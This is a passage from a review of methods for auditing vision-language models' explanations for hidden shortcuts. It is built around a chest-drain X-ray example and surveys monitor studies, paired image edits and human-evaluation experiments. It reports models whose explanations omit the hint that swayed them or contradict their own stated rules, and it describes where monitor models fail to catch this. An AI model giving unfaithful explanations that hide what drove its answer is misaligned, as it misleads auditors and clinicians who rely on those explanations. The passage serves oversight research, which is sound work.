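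An auditor can do better by reading many cases from the same model. If each explanation has a 10% chance of mentioning the drain, an auditor who reads 20 has an 88% chance of seeing it mentioned at least once. Even when no explanation mentions the drain, the model's errors may show a pattern. If 80% of collapsed lungs had a drain and the model's misses were unrelated to drains, there would be only a 0.8% chance (0.2³) that three misses in a row all lacked one. The radiologist in the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues noticed this kind of pattern.

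She can also change the image and ask the model again, or look for evidence inside the model.

### Do the explanations really match?

In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader can tell if a model relied on text or on the image. They took maths problems whose image contained the whole question and added a written hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the user's own guess, a leaked exam solution or a line from a debugging file. They used only problems that the model usually solved without a hint, and drew ten responses with the hint and ten without, so any consistent shift towards the hinted answer came from the text. All the hints except the debugging line consistently produced such a shift.

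The readers in this study were other VLMs, which the researchers call monitors. In one task, the monitor was told that there might be a hint and had to classify whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. In the other, it was not told about any hint and had to classify whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the image.

Which task was easier depended on the model's training. The text-or-image question worked better for models trained only to follow instructions, because their short explanations seldom mentioned the hint but often contradicted the picture. The question about hints worked better for models trained to reason at length, because they mentioned the hint more often. A monitor that didn't know about the hint often mistook these models' long, fluent explanations for real reasoning about the picture.

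The second premise therefore failed for both kinds of model, but the monitor benefited only when given the right question. A hospital auditor's position is closer to that of the monitor that wasn't told about the hint, because nobody tells her which cue to suspect. A more capable monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, did about as well as the original on the text-or-image question, although the researchers tried it on only one hint and two models. This suggests that the difficulty comes partly from the text, not only from the reader.

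Putting the hint in the picture instead of the text usually made little difference to its influence or to how easily the monitor detected it. The exception was the debugging line, which for most models changed answers when it was in the picture but had too little effect to study when it was in the text. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues suggest that subtle cues may have more influence when they are in the image, as a chest drain would be.

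The same study offers one reason why explanations might not reveal a shortcut. Across 18 VLMs, the model often favoured its final answer before it wrote any reasoning or within the first few steps, and later steps mostly strengthened that preference. Text that a model writes after settling on an answer may not mention what led to it. But the models trained to reason at length kept getting more accurate on maths problems as they wrote more steps.

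Sometimes the explanation contradicts the answer. *When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) asked five VLMs how much of an object must be a given colour to count as that colour, and what colour the object in a partly coloured line drawing was. In one response, GPT-5-mini set the threshold at 50%, noted that the apple was mostly white, and answered "red". It broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had a strongly expected colour.

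The likely hidden cause is the model's knowledge that apples are red. When the drawings had no colour, four of the five VLMs still named a colour for objects like apples in 15% to 25% of cases, but never for plain shapes. Claude Opus 4.6 and the 173 human participants never made this mistake.

Nemitz and colleagues are generous in concluding that people follow their stated rules. People asked at the start of the survey set an average threshold of 60% for calling an object coloured, but they began doing so at about 33%. By the standard applied to the models, someone who says 60% and then calls a 40% red apple "red" has broken her rule. The researchers attribute this gap to people overestimating how much of a drawing is coloured. Their explanation is plausible because people behaved the same way with every type of drawing, whereas the models broke their rules mainly on objects with an expected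 colour and could estimate the coloured area accurately.

An auditor could catch GPT-5-mini's contradiction because the researchers had asked it for a numerical rule. An explanation of an X-ray rarely specifies how visible a lung edge must be for the model to answer yes, so the auditor has less to check.

### The chest drain as a paired test

A paired test compares a model's responses to two images that differ only in the suspected cue. For the patient with the collapsed lung, the builder would make three edited copies of the film. The table shows how three models would answer if one used the lung edge, one used the drain, and one answered yes when it detected either.

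| Version of the film | Uses the lung edge | Uses the drain | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with collapse and drain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Collapse, drain erased | Yes | No | Yes |
| Collapse erased, drain kept | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both erased | No | No | No |

All three models answer yes to the original, and all might explain that answer by describing the lung edge. Erasing the drain exposes the model that uses only the drain, but not the model that accepts either cue, because the lung edge is still enough for a yes. To catch that model, the builder has to erase the collapse and keep the drain.

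The model's explanations can help reveal a shortcut, as can its answers. Suppose the drain-based model is given the film with the drain removed, answers no and writes that both lungs reach the chest wall. The lung edge is still visible, so a radiologist can flag this as a false observation. Removing the drain has made the shortcut produce an error that the radiologist can see. It also casts doubt on the explanation of the original film, since the model reported the lung edge only when the drain was there.

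Partial reliance is harder to see. The model might still answer yes when the drain is removed, but with less certainty or less often, so the builder should ask about each version several times. If the model answers yes nine times in ten with the drain and five times in ten without it, the drain raised the chance of a yes by about 40 percentage points on this film.

Editing a film can change the model's answer for reasons other than the missing drain, such as a smudge left by the software. To check for this, the builder can retouch a patch of the same size elsewhere on the film. If retouching changes 5% of answers across a set of films and erasing the drain changes 30%, losing the drain accounts for about 25 of those 30 percentage points.

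The edits need a radiologist's attention too. *RadEdit* (2023), which presents an image editor for testing medical models, describes a drain on an X-ray as two parallel thin white lines. The drain lies where the trapped air collects, so careless erasing could damage the lung edge. Removing the lung collapse while keeping the drain is no safer. An earlier editor, LANCE, removed the drain along with the collapse in one film. In another, it left most of the drain but turned the collapse into something that looked like a wire. *RadEdit* avoids these errors by using outlines of both the collapse and the drain.

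Images from newer editing models still need checking. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that an edited X-ray can show the requested change but also alter another finding or move a medical device.

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, developed a paired test for image classifiers, which write no explanations. They use software to add or remove a feature such as a drain or pacemaker, then measure how much the classifier's confidence changes. To validate the test, they train classifiers on sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases have the suspected feature, and check that adding or removing it affects the classifiers with more biased training more. Someone building a similar test for VLMs could validate it the same way, after training a shortcut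 into them.

Some cues affect the whole image, so erasing one part won't remove them. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) handles cues such as scanner type by generating a new version of the film that is meant to keep the patient's anatomy.

A builder who doesn't trust edited films can use real ones from different patients. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) tested classifiers on sets of 100 films, with equal numbers for each combination of collapse and drain. But Weng and colleagues point out that a gap in performance between such groups can't confirm a shortcut. For example, patients with drains may have larger collapses.

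Auditors can edit the explanation instead of the image. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Basu (2026) changes details in a medical VLM's reasoning, such as the side of the body or the severity of a finding, and gives the altered reasoning back to the model. If changing "right lung" to "left lung" doesn't change the answer to a question about the side, the answer probably didn't depend on that statement, though the test wouldn't identify the drain.

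### Swapping the whole image

Zafar, Krishna Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Grounding in Multimodal Medical Reasoning*, ran a cruder test that needs no image editing. They tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small VLM, on 400 medical questions with the correct image, a blank grey image or an image from another question. One version had no extra medical training. The other two were trained on medical questions, with rewards for correct answers, one using text alone and the other using text with images.

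Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* asked two medically trained models whether a patient's liver was normal. Given the right image, an abdominal CT scan, both models began their explanations with almost the same sentence. When the researchers replaced the scan with a chest X-ray, both identified the mismatch. The model trained with images declined to answer, but the model trained on text alone described a normal liver anyway. An auditor who saw only the explanations of the CT scan would have had little reason to expect this difference.

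| Model | Right image | Another question's image | Blank image | Answers that changed with the other image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra medical training | 56.5% | 43.8% | 43.5% | 48.2% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| Trained on text and images | 58.8% | 48.8% | 46.3% | 39.8% |

The first three columns of numbers show accuracy. The model trained with images was the most accurate, but its answers changed least often when the image changed. Between 68% and 74% of the models' responses described something in the image. In 38% to 43% of all responses, the model did this but gave the same answer when shown the wrong image. Zafar and colleagues call this hallucinated visual reasoning.

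That label is too strong, because an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the image. Yes and no are equally common answers to the liver question, so a model that read every image correctly would still give the same answer to two random images half the time.

The model trained with images was 10 percentage points more accurate with the right image than with the wrong one, so it used images to some extent. But it answered nearly half the questions correctly without the relevant image. On one benchmark of microscope slides, the text-trained model scored higher with the wrong images (65%) than with the right ones (56%), although with 100 questions that difference could easily be chance.

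An image swap can show that a model relies heavily on the question's wording, but it can't identify a drain as the shortcut, because replacing the whole film removes the drain, the lung edge and everything else at once.

### What four radiologists could judge

In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) combined altered inputs with expert ratings. They asked six VLMs questions about chest X-rays and added cues to the text or the image. An automatic evaluator then scored the explanations for clinical fidelity (roughly, whether the reasoning fits the medical evidence), causal attribution (whether the explanation credits what influenced the answer) and confidence calibration, which concerns how certain the explanation sounds.

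Four radiologists also rated explanations, and the researchers compared their ratings with the evaluator's using Kendall's tau-b, which measures how consistently two raters order items. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. The last column below converts tau-b to the share of pairs that the raters would put in the same order if there were no ties.

| Quality | Agreement between evaluator and radiologists (tau-b) | Pairs in the same order |
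|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 0.670 | 84% |
| Clinical fidelity | 0.387 | 69% |
| Confidence | 0.091 | 55% |

All three values fell within the range of agreement among the radiologists. For at least one pair of radiologists, therefore, agreement on confidence was 0.091 or lower, which is close to no agreement. The low value may reflect the difficulty of judging tone more than a flaw in the evaluator.

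Radiologists and the automatic evaluator agreed strongly about which explanations credit a cue, but this doesn't show that either can detect a hidden shortcut. Anyone who knows about a cue can check whether an explanation mentions it. To establish that the cue changed the answer, they have to compare that answer with the model's response when the cue is absent.

The proprietary models scored only 25.0% on attribution and the open-source ones 1.4%, although some open-source models answered just as accurately. The gap in clinical fidelity was much smaller (36.1% against 31.7%). Moll and colleagues also found that a model could acknowledge a cue without grounding its reasoning in the evidence, and that cues in the text changed explanations more than cues in the image. An auditor probably can't rely on an open-source model to mention the drain.

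### Testing people on related tasks

Three studies tested people on tasks related to finding shortcuts, but none of them used written explanations from a VLM with a known shortcut.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which steps in a chain of thought influence later ones. The study was text-only, and the participants were 80 university graduates, not experts in the models. The chains of thought came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solving simple maths problems. The researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. If the new sentence meant something different from the original, the deleted sentence had influenced the original.

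Each participant answered 50 questions, choosing the influential sentence from four options. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which is 0.05 on the rescaled score. Nobody scored above 48%, and people with a scientific background or more experience of AI did no better. The most popular choice was right on only 40% of questions, so pooling participants' answers helped only a little.

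These results are less damning than they look, because they show that people can't predict how a model's text will change when a sentence is removed, which is a different skill from identifying the model's main reason for an answer. One problem asked how far a man runs if he sprints 60 metres three times a session, three times a week. The test's answer for the most influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Removing it changed how the model's next sentence began, but that doesn't mean the answer depended on it. A reader who picked the sentence containing the numbers would have been marked wrong, even though the model needed those numbers to solve the problem.

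Scores also differed greatly between the models. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance. Because this difference is so large and there were only 50 questions, the average could change considerably with other models or problems.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested people on actual shortcuts. The models were image classifiers that wrote no reasons, so the researchers used other forms of explanation. They trained shortcuts into some of the models, for example by adding a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of one age group. To confirm that a model had learned this shortcut, they added the tag to other X-rays and checked that this changed the model's prediction to that age group for more than 85% of them.

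In the human test, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, told |
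|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map of important pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about possible shortcuts and saw concept scores clearly rejected the shortcut model. To compute a concept score, a researcher collects images that contain a concept, such as a hospital tag, finds the pattern they produce in the model's internal activity, and measures how strongly that pattern affects the model's output. The researcher has to choose the concept first, so scores for the bones of the hand would not reveal that a model relied on a tag, and scores for the lung edge might not reveal that it relied on a drain.

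Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who didn't know what to look for, which is right if success means rejecting the model. But when these people saw heat maps or concept scores, their median rating for the shortcut model was a point lower than for the normal one, while participants who saw no explanation rated the two equally. These explanations seem to have raised some doubt, although a median on a five-point scale is a coarse measure.

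Heat maps also raised false alarms. On X-rays with a tag, the maps of normal models often highlighted the tag even though those models didn't rely on it. An auditor who trusted the maps could have wrongly concluded that a normal model was using a shortcut.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a follow-up, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. It evaluates explanations by how well they distinguish shortcut models from normal ones. But someone auditing a single hospital system usually has no normal version to compare it with.

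In the third study, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw an AI's predictions with explanations, and 231 saw the predictions alone. The AI was a predictive model, not a VLM that wrote out its reasons.

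*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that a standard AI with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not reduce this harm, even though they showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

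Unlike the auditor in the drain case, these clinicians saw an explanation that displayed the shortcut, but this didn't protect their diagnoses. They may not have recognised the highlighted bone as a warning, or they may have recognised it and still been unable to work out the right diagnosis. Like the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, this one measured diagnoses and not whether clinicians detected the shortcut, so its results don't show which happened.

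## Aids that change what the auditor sees

The trial by Jabbour and colleagues showed that showing readers more information doesn't guarantee better judgements. Researchers have tried adding quality scores, counterarguments, new layouts and critiques by other models. Evaluating each aid means checking whether it helped people detect errors or only changed how readily they flag reasoning as wrong.

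None of the four experiments below recruited experts. In three of them, people judged whether the model's answer was right, not whether its reasoning was sound. In those three, a hit is rejecting a wrong answer and a false alarm is rejecting a right one.

### Scoring the explanation

A blind person who asks a VLM about a photograph can't check the explanation against the picture. For people in this position, *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) introduces two scores that software calculates from the explanation.

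The first, visual fidelity, is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms. A language model turns the claims into yes-or-no questions, where "yes" means the claim is true. A VLM (GPT-4o in the main tests) then answers them using the image.

The second, contrastiveness, measures how much the explanation favours the model's answer over the alternatives. The software masks every answer option that appears in the explanation and turns each option into a sentence. Another model then estimates the probability that the masked explanation entails each sentence.

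contrastiveness = P(explanation entails the chosen answer) / sum of P(explanation entails each possible answer)

In the paper's example, a VLM has to identify the time of day in a photograph. It answers "noon", but the right answer is "afternoon". Its explanation mentions a clock on a building but not the time on it, and cites the shadows as evidence that the sun is at its highest point. The explanation's visual fidelity is 0.50. The entailment probability is 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and close to zero for the other options, so contrastiveness is about 0.57. Multiplying visual fidelity by contrastiveness gives 0.29.

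To test the scores, He and colleagues showed people a question and the answer and explanation given by an older VLM (LLaVA-v1.5-7B), but not the image. Half the answers were wrong. Each condition had 30 online participants per dataset, all with university degrees, and each person marked ten answers as correct, incorrect or unsure. On a dataset of everyday photographs, people who also saw the product of the two scores were 11.1 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the explanation. They believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often and rejected right ones 5.3 points less often.

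Hits therefore rose while false alarms fell. A change in willingness to flag could not explain this, because it would move both in the same direction. Together, the two changes add about 0.21 to the rescaled score. The estimate is rough, because each condition had only about 150 judgements of wrong answers. Even if these were independent, the margin of error on the 15.4-point difference would be about 11 points either way. The analysis also leaves out the "unsure" responses.

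The participants seem to have used the score to predict whether the answer was right. They did about equally well when the researchers gave the same numbers a different name or called them "AI confidence". Random numbers were less useful than real ones. Trusting a reliable number is sensible for someone who can't see the picture, but it involves little auditing of the explanation.

### When the auditor can see the image

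Part of the benefit will disappear for auditors who can see the image, because the score partly made up for not seeing it. The score might still help them decide where to look. In one version of the study, the researchers replaced the visual fidelity score with a list of the details the second model had and had not confirmed. People did at least as well with this list as with the score. A radiologist could use such a list to go straight to a doubtful claim about a rib. But when the researchers replaced the contrastiveness score with a description naming the other answers the explanation supported, people were less accurate than with the score.

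The list's accuracy depends on the model that checks the image. Three experts reviewed 210 of the verification questions, which were about ordinary photographs, and judged 95.0% of the answers correct. With about two questions per explanation, roughly one explanation in ten would contain a wrong answer if the mistakes were independent. On X-rays, a model that misses collapsed lungs, as two of the models Kale and Bajwa tested did, would probably reject a true statement about the lung edge.

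For the patient with the chest drain, the scores would help with only some of the flaws. Visual fidelity should fall when the explanation describes a broken rib that isn't there. It would stay at 1 for the explanation that cites a darker lung as evidence of a collapse, because the lung is darker. Contrastiveness would fall for that explanation only if the entailment model accounted for other causes of a darker lung. The explanation that omits the shortcut would score high on both measures, because its statements are all true and support the answer, so auditors would still need paired images to find the shortcut.

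The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones less well on harder questions. For LLaVA, the average product was 0.32 higher for right answers than for wrong ones on everyday photographs, but only 0.09 higher on university-level questions. Contrastiveness is also harder to score when a question has no fixed list of answers. For one such dataset, the researchers had GPT-4o invent three plausible wrong answers. They gave it the right answer so that it would avoid synonyms, but nobody would have that answer in a real audit.

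### Arguments for and against the answer

A critical reader may need a reason to doubt an explanation more than she needs a number. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether supplying such reasons helps, using text-only maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, chosen because they could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems.

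In each of five conditions, 25 people judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Three other groups also saw either R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, or a separately written case for each answer. The last group saw a dual explanation, in which another model gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

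Palod and colleagues report how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The table converts these figures to rejection rates and adds the rescaled score and d′.

| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Rescaled score | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Case for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.15 | 0.39 |
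| Full chain of thought | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Case for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The paper's figures only partly support the conclusion in its abstract that chains of thought and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only dual explanations help people tell the difference. The case for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but it raised acceptance of right ones by 13.6 points. The full chain of thought left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged (54.0% against 54.2%) and raised acceptance of right ones by 14.6 points. Overall accuracy with the chain of thought was 60.4%, the same as with the dual explanation.

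People who read the dual explanation, which argues both sides, became better at telling right answers from wrong ones without becoming more inclined to accept answers. The criterion c, which is higher for people who lean towards passing things, was 0.18 with no explanation and 0.19 with the dual explanation, compared with 0.39 with the full chain of thought and 0.42 with the case for the answer. That makes the dual explanation the better choice when believing a wrong answer is the worse mistake.

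These differences are small for a study of this size. Each condition had about 100 judgements of wrong answers and 100 of right ones. The dual explanation improved the rescaled score by 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.34 if the judgements are treated as independent. Half of the judgements came from the same four problems, and the main text reports no significance tests.

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Among those who thought they might solve it given time, accuracy was 47% with no explanation and 64% with the dual explanation. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 80% with no explanation and 62% with the dual one. The second group was probably small, so the drop could be chance. Even so, it is a warning for expert audits, since a fluent counterargument might talk a radiologist out of a correct judgement.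 The model wrote objections to every answer, including the right ones. For a correctly solved integral, it listed possible mistakes, such as a wrong sign, that the solution did not contain.

Counterarguments could be more useful for omissions, which readers often miss. If the explanation of the chest film doesn't mention that lung markings are missing, an auditor who reads the objection that the thin line might be a fold of skin would know what to check. Palod and colleagues did not plant omissions, so their results can't show whether counterarguments help auditors catch them.

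People were poor judges of an explanation's value. They said 83% of the time that the case for the answer helped them understand how the model had reached it, even though a different model had written that case afterwards. They said the same of the full chain of thought 56.5% of the time.

### Plain and structured layouts

Rearranging the reasoning can also make it easier for an auditor to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 answered text-only questions on arithmetic, general facts and logic in every format. The researchers kept only the problems it got right in all six, then planted one error in some of the responses. Participants chose the faulty step or said there was no error.

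| Format | Preferred overall | Clean responses flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority choice from several chains | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

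The plain chain had the fewest false alarms and the most accurate localisation, although more people preferred the plan. Participants most often chose the format with smaller problems as the best for locating errors and evaluating critically, but it had the highest false-alarm rate. As with the helpfulness ratings, a designer who relied on auditors' preferences would have chosen the wrong display.

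The gap in false alarms could easily be chance. Each person judged each format once for errors, so about half of the 50 judgements per format concerned clean responses. The reported rates match 2 false alarms in 26 for the plain chain and 5 in 24 for the smaller problems. The gap in localisation between the plain chain and the plan is too large to dismiss as chance.

Lim and colleagues don't report a separate hit rate. If their localisation figures cover all the flawed responses, including the ones people passed, they are right-reason hit rates. Subtracting the false-alarm rates then gives 0.88 for the plain chain, 0.70 for the smaller problems and 0.38 for the plan.

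These scores are probably higher than they would be in a real audit, because participants saw the same problem in all six formats, some clean and some with an error. Someone who had just read that a total was 42 could notice, without checking the arithmetic, that the next version gave 48. The mix of questions also differed, since only the smaller problems and the template had planted errors in the factual questions, which may have been harder.

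In a separate task, people identified the step that led most directly to the answer and a step that introduced an important supporting fact. Agreement was low in every format, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.11 and 0.37 for the key step and between 0.05 and 0.48 for the supporting one. Splitting the reasoning into smaller problems did not help people agree, with alpha at 0.19 for the key step and 0.05 for the supporting one. This is another reason to have auditors report every flaw, not only those they think matter.

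*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Schröppel (2026), tested a more elaborate layout. It divides the reasoning into steps, each restating what a reader needs to check it, and labels goals, premises and partial results. Clicking on a statement highlights the earlier ones it depends on. A user who finds a mistake can comment on that step, and the model redoes the reasoning from there.

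Eighty online participants each checked four answers to maths word problems, two of them wrong. No participant saw images. Ratings for usefulness and ease of use were higher among the 37 people with the new layout than among the 43 with plain chains. But the new-layout group judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for the plain-chain group, a difference that was not significant.

Schröppel doesn't report hits and false alarms separately, but another figure in the paper implies that only 13 of the 37 people with the new layout recognised at least one wrong answer, compared with 24 of the 43 with plain chains. Given the overall accuracy, the hit rate must have been about 24% to 35% with the new layout and 36% to 56% with plain chains, with false alarm rates of at most 11% and 20% respectively. Both groups accepted most of what they read, and the new layout may have made people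 even more accepting.

Schröppel suggests length as one possible reason. Steps that repeat their context made the responses about three times as long. An expert with five minutes per explanation might spend that time reading restated premises.

### Critiques by another model

A second model can also read the explanation and flag steps as possible errors. This aid comes closest to doing the audit itself, so its value depends on how good its critiques are and how the auditor uses them.

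In *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected 1,645 answers from seven VLMs and split the reasoning into 5,604 steps. Three computer-science students marked each step as correct or incorrect and explained every error. The researchers then scored critics on how well they judged the answers, judged the steps and explained the errors, and combined the three results into one score out of 100. A human critic scored 86.5 and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 52.4.

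The human score came from one person, who had helped write the reference critiques. This person was also given the correct answers, and so scored perfectly on judging answers. Replacing that result with GPT-4o's would lower the human score to about 74, still well ahead. Knowing the answers must have helped with judging the steps too, so the true gap was probably even smaller.

The models in *VISCO* are several generations old. *MMErroR*, from 2026, suggests a narrower gap between models and experts, although its task is different.

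The older models were worse at criticising claims about the image than at criticising reasoning, while the human critic was slightly better on images. They also called answers incorrect less often than the annotators did. After finding one error, they tended to mark later steps as wrong even when those steps didn't depend on it. An auditor using such a critic would get too little warning about misread images and too many false alarms about the steps that follow a real mistake.

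Wu and colleagues improved the critics with a method called LookBack, which is similar to visual fidelity. The model turns each step into questions, answers them from the image, then writes its critique. GPT-4o's score rose from 52.2 to 57.7, but the share of responses it marked incorrect also rose, from 24% to 33%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flagging more responses.

### Deferring to the critic

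*VISCO* shows that human critiques helped models correct their answers far more than the models' own critiques did. It doesn't test whether a model's critique helps a person. An auditor might adopt the model's verdict instead of checking it.

Suppose an auditor working alone flags 70% of flawed explanations and 20% of clean ones, for a rescaled score of 0.50. Suppose also that her critic flags 50% of the flawed explanations and 10% of the clean ones, for a score of 0.40, and that the two make independent mistakes.

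| How she uses the critic | Hits | False alarms | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 70% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Flags whatever either of them would flag | 85% | 28% | 0.57 |
| Adopts its verdict every time | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Flags only what both of them would flag | 35% | 2% | 0.33 |

The same critic can raise or lower the auditor's score, depending on how she uses it. She does worst when she assumes that whatever the critic doesn't flag is sound, because she then misses half of the flaws she would have caught alone. Mammography readers appear to have made this mistake when software failed to mark a cancer. An auditor has more chances to make it with a critic that seldom flags flaws.

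If the auditor and the critic tend to miss the same flaws, flagging everything that either would flag helps less than the table suggests. The auditor could also do better than any row in the table by checking each of the critic's objections against the image and dropping the false ones.

As a precaution, the auditor can record her verdict before she sees the critique. She can then add flags, but must give a reason for removing any. This helps preserve the flags she raised on her own, though it takes more reading time. It won't help with hidden shortcuts, because the critic has no more evidence of them than she does.

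The table below shows the change each aid made, in percentage points. The baseline is the explanation alone for the quality score, the answer alone for the next four rows, and a plain chain of thought for the two layouts.

| Aid | Auditors | Images or text only | Effect on hits | Effect on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of visual fidelity and contrastiveness | Online participants, 30 per condition | Image questions, image hidden | Up 15.4 | Down 5.3 |
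| Case for the answer | High-school graduates, 25 per condition | Text only | Down 3.8 | Down 13.6 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | High-school graduates, 25 per condition | Text only | Up 3.2 | Down 5.6 |
| Full chain of thought | High-school graduates, 25 per condition | Text only | Up 0.2 | Down 14.6 |
| Case for and against the answer | High-school graduates, 25 per condition | Text only | Up 7.3 | Down 7.3 |
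| Smaller problems solved in order | 50 people from university classes | Text only | Faulty step identified: down 5.0 | Up 13.1 |
| Self-contained, labelled steps | 80 online participants | Text only | Probably down | Unclear, at most 11% |
| Critique by another model | None; *VISCO* compared critics | Images | Not measured | Not measured |
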